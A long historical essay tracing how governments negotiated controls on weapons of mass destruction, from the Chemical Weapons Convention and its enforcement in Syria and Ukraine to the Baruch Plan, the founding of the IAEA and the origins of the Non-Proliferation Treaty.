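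In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The United States had about 28,000 tonnes and the Soviet Union about 40,000. The agreement never entered into force, but it showed other governments that the two largest owners were prepared to destroy most of their stocks, whether or not a worldwide treaty followed.

The United States wanted to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined the convention. Many developing countries worried that this would create a second Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with one rule for the powerful and another for everyone else. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush gave up the reserve and the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The German diplomat Adolf von Wagner, who chaired the chemical weapons talks at the Conference on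 Disarmament, then put together a compromise text, which the conference sent to the UN in September 1992. The convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days.

The timing suggests that the end of the Cold War, more than Iraq's gas attacks, explains the breakthrough that led to the convention. Iraq had used gas for four years before the Soviet Union changed its position on inspections. Around the same time, the Soviet Union also accepted inspections of military exercises in 1986 and of missile bases in December 1987, neither of which had anything to do with gas. Earlier gas attacks in Ethiopia, China and Yemen had not led governments to agree a new treaty.

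But the thaw did not add inspections to the BWC. The comparison is imperfect because germ laboratories are harder to inspect than chemical plants, but it suggests that the negotiators also needed a reason to give chemical weapons priority. Iraq's gas attacks had given them one. In January 1989, ten months after Halabja, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the Protocol and urge the Geneva conference to finish quickly. The Gulf War of 1991 also mattered. Coalition troops had prepared for Iraqi gas attacks that never came, and about ten weeks after the fighting stopped, Bush gave up the American right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

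The convention opened for signature four years and nine months after Halabja, and eight years and nine months after the UN first confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons. Both intervals are far shorter than the 78 years from Ypres, but negotiations had begun before each event.

### How the convention works

The CWC closed the main gaps in the Protocol. Its parties promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which covers civil wars, retaliation and attacks on countries that have not joined. They may not attach reservations to its articles. They also may not transfer the weapons, which the Protocol did not address, as the Hoover Institution essay notes.

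A chemical weapon is any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for a purpose the convention forbids. Chlorine for treating water is therefore legal, while the same chlorine in a bomb is not. This broad definition matters because many poisons have civilian uses and chemists keep inventing new ones. The convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and how closely inspectors watch:

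| Schedule | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with little or no use except as weapons | Sarin, mustard gas |
| 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients for weapons that industry uses in modest amounts | Some ingredients of nerve agents |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large amounts | Phosgene, used in plastics |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. The parties can amend the schedules, and first did so in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents after an attack in England. Chlorine, the gas used at Ypres, is not on any schedule, so inspectors do not routinely track it.

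Each new party has 30 days to declare its weapons, its production sites and the relevant parts of its chemical industry. The OPCW in The Hague then checks these declarations by routinely inspecting military sites and commercial plants, and its inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed. Member states run the organisation through an annual conference and an Executive Council of 41 members.

A party can demand a challenge inspection of a site that another state has not declared. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let it into the requested area. A three-quarters majority of the Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it would be embarrassed if the inspection found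 nothing.

The convention gave countries with chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, until April 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States, where residents near several depots had opposed incinerators, finished on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline.

### What happened to the weapons

Destroying the American stock completed the convention's largest task. Later that year, the parties formally acknowledged that all declared stockpiles were gone (OPCW, 2024). Eight countries had declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The CWC had eliminated its members' declared stocks under inspection, and no earlier gas treaty had attempted to eliminate stocks at all. But inspectors could count only what governments declared, and Egypt, which had used gas in Yemen, never joined.

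Syria was also outside the convention when its forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, into suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. The attack killed hundreds of people according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026), or more than 1,400 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The United States threatened air strikes, then negotiated a deal with Russia for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the CWC on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. It could make a binding commitment so quickly because the treaty, the inspectors and the destruction procedures already existed.

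Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Ships took them abroad in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. But Syria had not declared everything. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that Syrian forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and that the United States responded with air strikes both times.

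At first the OPCW could establish whether an attack had happened but not who was responsible. In 2018 its members created a team to identify those behind attacks in Syria. The team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on one village in 2017. Members then suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks. Asharq Al-Awsat reported the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions and Russia and China among those opposed. According to Newsday, it was the first time the organisation had punished a member in this way.

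The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor let the investigators into the country for the first time. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more. The finding came more than nine years after the attack. The team is not a court and cannot formally rule that a state has violated the convention.

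The new access has also shown how much the old declaration left out. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. That month the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported that 19 of 26 questions about the declaration remained open and that more than 100 further locations might have been involved in the programme. It also said that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

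Syria amended its declaration in June, and in July the Executive Council restored its voting rights by consensus, according to DW. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, according to ThePrint's account of a UN briefing, so their destruction provides little information about any missing nerve agent. In early November a team identified more equipment that may have been used to make or use chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

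Syria was weak enough for other states to threaten it and later suspend it. Russia, which destroyed its declared stock under the same convention, is a harder case. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2025) confirmed in February that grenades from Ukrainian positions contained CS, a common tear gas, and it found CS again in a June report cited by the European Union (2025). It did not say in either report who had used the grenades. Russian diplomats told TASS that the OPCW's reports on Ukraine had no real basis.

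On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation, conducted with OPCW help, that linked one such attack to Russian forces for the first time. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) describes the main evidence as a video on a pro-Russian channel, which investigators say shows a drone dropping a tear-gas grenade on Ukrainian soldiers in September 2024. Ukraine claims there have been about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, and that 3,000 of them required medical care. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. Tear gas is far less deadly than sarin or chlorine, but it can drive soldiers out of trenches into gunfire.

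Britain regards Russia as the gravest threat to the convention. Its November statement, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, also cites the 2018 Novichok attack in England and allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas in the war and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. The organisation's staff have no power to open an investigation unless member states act first, as the director-general explained in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

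## From Hiroshima to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1945 to 1957

Governments started trying to control the atomic bomb much sooner after its first use than they had with gas. In September 1944, before Hiroshima, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, urged international agreements to prevent secret weapons research and surprise attacks. They expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

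On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada, which had worked on the bomb together, proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed to the idea in December. On 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission* (1946). Of the 51 members, 47 voted for it and none against.

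The UN General Assembly asked the commission for proposals on four subjects: exchanging basic science, keeping atomic energy peaceful, eliminating atomic weapons "from national armaments", and protecting states that complied "by way of inspection and other means". The work was to proceed in stages, and each was meant to give governments the confidence to start the next. But the resolution did not specify whether elimination or inspection should come first, and the talks later broke down largely over that question.

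The resolution also did not require anyone to give up anything. On security matters, the commission answered to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had asked for this arrangement in December, as Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The American government needed a plan to put to the new commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee that gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, the head of a large public electricity and dam-building agency, and the best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* in March 1946, after about seven weeks. Its title page lists the consultants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,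 1946), but people usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants unanimously rejected the first idea they considered, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. A country that makes fuel for power stations goes through most of the steps needed to make a bomb, so if governments owned such plants, only their promises would keep them from making weapons. Inspectors would also have to understand the technology as well as the people they were inspecting did, since they could not search for a kind of factory they had never heard of.

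Inspection would also create human problems. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers on such policing. Every government would suspect its rivals of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

They proposed transferring the dangerous work from governments to an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that turned them into material for bombs. Governments and companies could continue with safer activities, such as medical research, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be unlawful and inspectors would not need to work out what it was for.

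The plan depended on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so anyone who wanted a bomb had to start with it. The consultants thought this gave the problem "definable boundaries", which it would not have had if people could make bombs from clay or iron.

They were less definite about when the Americans would give up their own bombs. One of their conditions was that a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed. Acheson's committee added in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. The order of steps was therefore a difficulty before the plan reached the UN.

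### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and most of its powers but allowed for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities instead of requiring ownership.

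His main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He wanted no permanent member of the Security Council to be able to veto them, because there might be little time for debate. A country building a bomb from nothing might take several years, but one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

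The American press mostly approved, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic". The Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted on the Council, so the veto was its main legal protection there. Acheson also thought the clause would achieve very little, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. He expected the clause to ruin any chance of Soviet agreement.

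Baruch was also more explicit that the control system had to be working and the punishments in force before the Americans would stop making bombs, dispose of those they had, and hand over what they knew about producing atomic energy.

### The Soviet reply and the order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed this order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy existing bombs within three months and, within six, pass laws to punish violations, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported. A committee would meanwhile study how to make sure states complied. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances".

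| Step | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States agree on a treaty that creates the Authority | States agree on a treaty that bans the bomb |
| 2 | The Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | Owners destroy their bombs within three months |
| 3 | The Authority takes control of dangerous plants, with punishments in force | Each state passes laws against violations within six months |
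| 4 | The United States gives up its bombs and remaining secrets | States set up international controls, in a form still to be settled |

Each government's plan put the risk of failure on the other. If the American plan had broken down after the second step, foreigners would have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was and taken control of it, while the United States still had its bombs and the factories to make more. If the Soviet plan had broken down after the second step, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way to know whether anyone else was building one. They would still have had the scientists and plants to start again, but they would have lost their lead in finished weapons.

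Washington would not surrender the bomb before adequate controls were in place, partly because the Americans were bringing their armies home from Europe while large Soviet forces stayed there, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Department of Energy history. Baruch also pointed out that earlier attempts at "simple renunciation" of weapons had failed. The Soviet draft resembled the Geneva Protocol in having no inspectors, though it went further by banning production.

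The Soviet Union had its own reasons. Baruch had set no date for the last step, and the majority that would decide whether the controls were adequate would probably side with the United States. That July, the Americans tested two more atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific. Congress also passed a law forbidding the government to share industrial atomic information with other countries until Congress was satisfied with the international safeguards. Wu thinks this may have made other governments doubt that the Americans would ever give up their monopoly.

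### How the talks failed

In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals, both as a whole and in part. He told a committee that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. A committee of scientists then considered only the technical side. It reported in the autumn that it found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, but it did not address whether governments would accept such control.

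In the last days of December 1946, the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. Baruch resigned soon afterwards. The vote had little practical value because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and according to the Department of Energy history, the plan was dead by early 1947.

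The talks continued for nearly three more years, partly because no government wanted the blame for ending them. The commission produced a second report in September 1947, which the Security Council never discussed. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to six, but the vote was not binding. In November 1949 the Assembly allowed the talks to stop.

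In 1948 the Soviet government softened its position and became willing for a ban and a system of control to take effect at the same time. The two sides still did not reach a treaty, because they disagreed about who should own the plants and how freely inspectors could move.

### Could any version have succeeded?

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, doubts that Stalin wanted an agreement. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he examines the late-1946 cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. In November Stalin agreed to add permanent control and special inspection bodies under the Security Council.

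Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, which casts doubt on this apparent progress. Holloway thinks he also wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative would help him do that. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, but his account fits the documents.

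Wu puts more of the responsibility on Washington. She argues that the Americans relied too much on a technically sound plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet government would need in order to accept it. In a 1974 article, the historian Barton Bernstein blamed both sides because neither would take the risks the other required. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm, which supports Bernstein's view.

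Baruch's veto clause probably made the plan easier to refuse, but dropping it would not have been enough to win Soviet agreement. The Acheson-Lilienthal report would have required Stalin to open his country's mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans kept their bombs for an unstated period. He probably would not have accepted that in 1946, when he already had a bomb programme of his own.

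There is a stronger case that governments missed a chance at a smaller agreement. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that states keep their own atomic plants and that international inspectors visit them periodically and investigate suspected violations through special inquiries. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who took part in the talks, later asked whether this had been a forerunner of the NPT. Western governments rejected the proposal as too weak, partly because inspectors would regularly see only the plants that governments declared, so nobody found out whether Stalin would have let the inspectors in.

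### The arms race during the stalemate

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about a year after the earliest date Bush and Conant had thought possible. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Any agreement would now have to disarm two rivals at once, whereas earlier talks had been about whether the United States would give up its monopoly.

Britain followed in October 1952 with a test off the coast of Australia. A month later the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device, which was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb.

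On 1 March 1954 the Americans tested another hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini. It exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands more than 100 kilometres away, and the people there suffered burns and had to leave their homes. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and made all 23 crew members ill. The radio operator died that September.

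Castle Bravo was in some ways a second demonstration of the bomb's danger, because it gave people far from any battlefield reason to fear the bomb in peacetime. Within weeks Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to tests. But Eisenhower had proposed the IAEA three months before the explosion, so Castle Bravo did not cause it. The explosion's influence is easier to see in the campaign that led to the limited test ban of 1963.

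The stockpiles grew even more than the power of the bombs. In 1946 the United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. By 1957 the United States had about 5,500 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 650.

This growth made the original aim much harder to achieve. In 1946 inspectors would have had to account for the output of a few American plants over a couple of years. A decade later two rival industries had made so much plutonium and enriched uranium that a small error in the accounts could hide enough for many bombs. The Soviet government acknowledged in a disarmament proposal of May 1955 that a state could now hide bomb material from any system of control. The failure of the first talks therefore postponed a comprehensive agreement and removed some of the means of verifying one.

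### Atoms for Peace

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to speak frankly to the public about the danger of nuclear war. His staff's early drafts described little except destruction, and he asked for something more hopeful. He gave the resulting speech, known as "Atoms for Peace", to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953.

Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency that would work somewhat like a bank. The governments with the most uranium and bomb material would deposit some of it. The agency would guard these deposits and give them out for farming, medicine and electricity, especially in countries short of power. He presented the plan's ability to begin without a worldwide system of inspection and control as an advantage, because the great powers had failed to agree on such a system for seven years.

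The consultants of 1946 had wanted to take dangerous work out of governments' hands before it spread. Under Eisenhower's plan, governments would keep the work and receive help with it if they accepted checks that they were not misusing the help. Countries with bombs would keep them. These countries would deposit some material that could otherwise be used in weapons, but they would choose how much.

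Eisenhower hoped that a small joint project would build trust for larger ones, but he also wrote in his diary two days after the speech that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that Eisenhower was also trying to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to draw attention away from its military side. She argues more generally that governments regulate a technology partly to claim leadership in it.

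The Soviet government replied that small deposits would not reduce the danger of war and that states should first promise not to use atomic weapons. It also pointed out that power reactors produce plutonium, so helping more countries to build them would increase the world's supply of material for bombs. When Molotov explained this to John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, in Geneva in May 1954, Dulles replied that he would have to find a scientist to educate him further.

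Molotov was right about the physics, and the American consultants had based their report on much the same point eight years earlier. The Americans acknowledged the risk but thought inspectors could manage it. They also expected other countries to build reactors anyway, with Soviet or British help if not American, and preferred to have some influence over how they did it.

### Negotiating the Statute

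The Americans decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary, and began drafting a statute with a small group of countries that included Britain, France and Canada. In September 1954 the Soviet Union agreed to continue discussions without first getting the ban it had demanded on the use of nuclear weapons, largely because it did not want an American-led agency to dominate civil atomic energy worldwide.

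In early 1956 twelve governments met in Washington to revise the draft. The original group had grown to include the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. A conference of 81 states met at the UN in New York that September.

The hardest question was how far the agency's safeguards should reach. The Americans wanted them to cover the material the agency supplied and any plutonium that a reactor later made from it. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, objected that poor countries that needed help would have inspectors in their power industries indefinitely, while countries with their own uranium, or with bombs, would have none. The Soviet Union supported him, partly to win friends in Asia and Africa.

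Bhabha's complaint about unequal treatment was fair, but weaker safeguards would have let the agency give out material without knowing where it went, and still would not have put inspectors in American or Soviet weapons plants. Near the end of the conference, France and Switzerland helped find a compromise that let a country keep the plutonium it needed for research and for its reactors, under continuing safeguards, but allowed the agency to require it to deposit any surplus. The conference then approved the whole Statute unanimously.

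The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on a plan in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb and its stockpile was nine. They were able to agree on the agency, even though they now had thousands of bombs between them, mainly because it did not require either country to give up a weapon or admit an inspector to a weapons plant.

### What the agency could do in 1957

On paper, the IAEA had strong powers over the projects it helped. It could examine a reactor's design before approving it, require the operators to keep records and send reports, and approve how they treated used fuel. Its inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data" that concerned the safeguarded material or equipment. A country had to accept these conditions to receive the agency's help.

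Inspectors would report any violation to the director general, who would pass the report to the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body. The Board could tell the country to correct the violation and could notify all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It could also cut off help, ask for materials back and suspend the country's membership rights. Any further punishment was up to the Security Council, where the veto still applied, so the Soviet position of 1946 had prevailed on the point Baruch had cared about most.

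The agency had no authority over anything a country did without its help, unless that country or its supplier asked for safeguards. It could not look for secret plants or inspect the military programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain, and it owned none of the mines or factories that the 1946 consultants had wanted to put under international control. In effect, it relied on the method the consultants had rejected, inspecting plants that governments owned. But its task was much easier, because it only had to watch its own projects rather than enforce a worldwide ban.

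At first the agency had little chance to use even these limited powers. It wrote detailed inspection rules only in the following years. Eisenhower's bank also attracted few deposits. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, but the Soviet Union offered 50 and Britain 20. Few countries needed to borrow from the bank, because the United States had already signed about two dozen direct agreements to help other countries with research reactors. Under those agreements, American officials would do the checking instead of the IAEA's.

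### How far the IAEA was a response to Hiroshima

The agency grew out of the first reaction to the bomb. The 1946 resolution had called for inspections to protect states that complied, and the diplomats who wrote the Statute drew on ideas from the talks that followed. Without Hiroshima, states would have had much less reason to guard civil uranium so carefully.

Röhrlich warns that it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several prominent figures in the early nuclear years thought that nobody could stop it. Governments responded directly to Hiroshima by creating the UN commission in under six months, but it failed. The IAEA came from a second attempt, which owed at least as much to the hydrogen bomb, the hope of cheap electricity and Cold War competition for influence as to Hiroshima.

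The delay of almost twelve years therefore falls into three parts of similar length. For a little over four years, until November 1949, governments tried to agree on control of the bomb itself. For the next four, they exchanged disarmament proposals with little prospect of agreement. Creating the agency then took three years and seven months, from Eisenhower's speech to the Statute's entry into force, and most of the negotiators' difficulties were about electricity, uranium supplies and equal treatment rather than about weapons.

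## From the IAEA to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stronger inspections, 1958 to 1997

Three countries had nuclear weapons in 1958, and the new IAEA had no power to stop others from building them. That September Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that if governments could not agree to disarm, they could at least keep the weapons from spreading. He feared that a small state or a revolutionary group with a single bomb might draw the great powers into a nuclear war.

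In October Aiken proposed that countries with nuclear weapons should not supply them to others, and that the others should not make them. This exchange later became the core of the NPT. He asked for it only as a voluntary step during a pause in nuclear testing, but members of NATO, the American-led military alliance, still resisted. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the Americans were planning to share nuclear weapons with their allies, whose confidence in American protection had fallen after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Aiken withdrew his draft and settled for a vote on one paragraph about the danger of more countries getting nuclear weapons. The paragraph passed 37 to 0, with 44 abstentions.

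He tried again every year. In *The prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, Boland (1959) asked the UN on Ireland's behalf to discuss an agreement that would limit nuclear weapons to the countries that already had them. The next year's resolution passed by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, 1960).

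The Kennedy administration, which took office in 1961, was willing to overrule the doubts of several NATO allies. On 4 December the Assembly unanimously called for a treaty along Aiken's lines, as The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* recounts. The Irish diplomats had worded the resolution to avoid the question of NATO's nuclear sharing, and the Assembly adopted it by acclamation, which avoided a French vote against it. The unanimity therefore hid a disagreement that negotiators took another five years to settle.

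### What the Cuban Missile Crisis changed

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks the two governments were close to war. The crisis was a near miss in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. It ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

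Two agreements followed within a year. The table counts completed months from 28 October 1962.

| Milestone | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement, signature and entry into force | 20 June 1963 | 7 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, signature | 5 August 1963 | 9 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, entry into force | 10 October 1963 | 11 months |

The hotline was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reserved for emergencies. The Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for one, because messages between the leaders took hours to send and translate. Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* says it was no coincidence that the agreement came so soon after the crisis.

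The crisis had a less direct effect on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Governments had been discussing a test ban since 1955, largely because people feared radioactive fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958, but they could not agree on inspections. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban limited to the atmosphere, where other countries could detect a test without sending inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed testing, refused. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

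After the crisis both leaders were more willing to settle. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the American atomic energy programme, remembered Kennedy as "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation). In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted more. By July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn the offer, but he now accepted a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days.

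They got a treaty quickly because they dropped the part that had blocked agreement for years. Kennedy also had to promise the American military an ambitious programme of underground tests to win its support. As Kimball and Boese point out, the treaty greatly reduced fallout, which also reduced the public pressure to go further. So the nine months after the frightening near miss were spent finishing a long negotiation, on terms that one side had offered a year before the near miss.

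Kennedy hoped that the ban would also slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It could help only a little, because a country can build a simple bomb without testing it, as the Americans had done with the one they dropped on Hiroshima. France and China also refused to sign.

### Forecasts and the Chinese test

Kennedy's fear of that spread was already public. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, he said he was "haunted" by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, notes that Kennedy then said the number could reach 25 during the 1970s.

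A month earlier, Kennedy had seen a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, describes the study in the magazine Asterisk. McNamara listed eight countries that might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Many more could follow as the weapons became cheaper.

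The study was less alarming than Kennedy's summary of it. It rated only China's interest as high. It rated Japan's as very low and India's as low, though it noted that Japan's and India's depended on what China did. Many forecasters of the time assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one. This was a reasonable guess in 1960, but it was based on only the four countries that had built one by then. American officials had been making such predictions since 1957. According to the Wilson Center, the State Department expected that year that France, Sweden and West Germany would all have nuclear weapons within ten years, but only France did.

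China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The four existing nuclear powers were industrial countries with large scientific establishments, while China was poor and had lost Soviet technical help several years before. India and Japan, whose restraint had depended on China not having the bomb, might now reconsider building their own.

Within weeks President Lyndon Johnson set up a committee to review American policy, under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. The committee considered whether the United States should let some friendly countries, such as India and Japan, have nuclear weapons as a counterweight to China, but rejected the idea in its report of January 1965. It thought the spread of nuclear weapons would soon be impossible to control, and it recommended a worldwide treaty and a full test ban, even if this set back American plans for NATO. Johnson kept the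 report secret and did not adopt it at once. The United States presented a draft treaty that August, but it still left room for the NATO plans, so the committee's immediate influence was limited.

American intelligence was more cautious. In an October 1964 estimate, analysts gave India a better than even chance of building a bomb, but they wrongly thought Israel had probably not yet decided to build one, as Burr (2012) notes in *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities*. They also considered Japan and West Germany unlikely to build one, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*.

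### Did the treaty answer Hiroshima?

The NPT was mostly an attempt to prevent something that had not yet happened. When it opened for signature, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and its supporters feared a world with twenty or more. Hiroshima explains that fear, but the negotiation dates back only to Aiken's proposal of October 1958, nine years and eight months before the treaty opened for signature. The first American draft came less than three years before the opening. For most of the thirteen years between Hiroshima and Aiken's proposal, governments had attempted more ambitious agreements or argued over why those had failed.

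The NPT was only partly an example of foresight. American officials had expected other countries to get the bomb since before Hiroshima, and the 1946 plan was meant to prevent that, so the treaty came late relative to the warnings. The Chinese test also gave governments fresh evidence that the danger was real. Even so, the 23 years from Hiroshima to the NPT are a poor measure of how long governments take to respond to a disaster, because governments spent much of that time gradually accepting that they had to deal with a different problem, the spread of the bomb to more countries.

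### Bargaining over West Germany and the inspectors

The Soviet Union presented its own draft in September 1965. The Soviet and American governments both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about whether an alliance could share them. The Americans had proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries. Their draft allowed such arrangements as long as no additional country or organisation gained the power to use nuclear weapons independently. The Soviet draft banned even indirect access through an alliance.

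The Soviet government was mainly worried about West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil but could still gain a share in someone else's. The Americans thought that a country with a role in NATO's nuclear forces would have less reason to want its own bomb. Both sides were trying to keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power, but each thought the other's method was dangerous.

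Johnson had stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and NATO gradually replaced the idea with a committee where allies could discuss nuclear planning. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, regards settling West Germany's role as essential to the breakthrough of 1966 and 1967. In late 1966 the negotiators agreed on wording that banned the transfer of weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out the fleet. The Americans told their allies that the ban did not cover weapons kept under American control on allied territory, and the Soviet Union did not openly contest this. American bombs therefore remained in Europe, and some countries still object to the arrangement.

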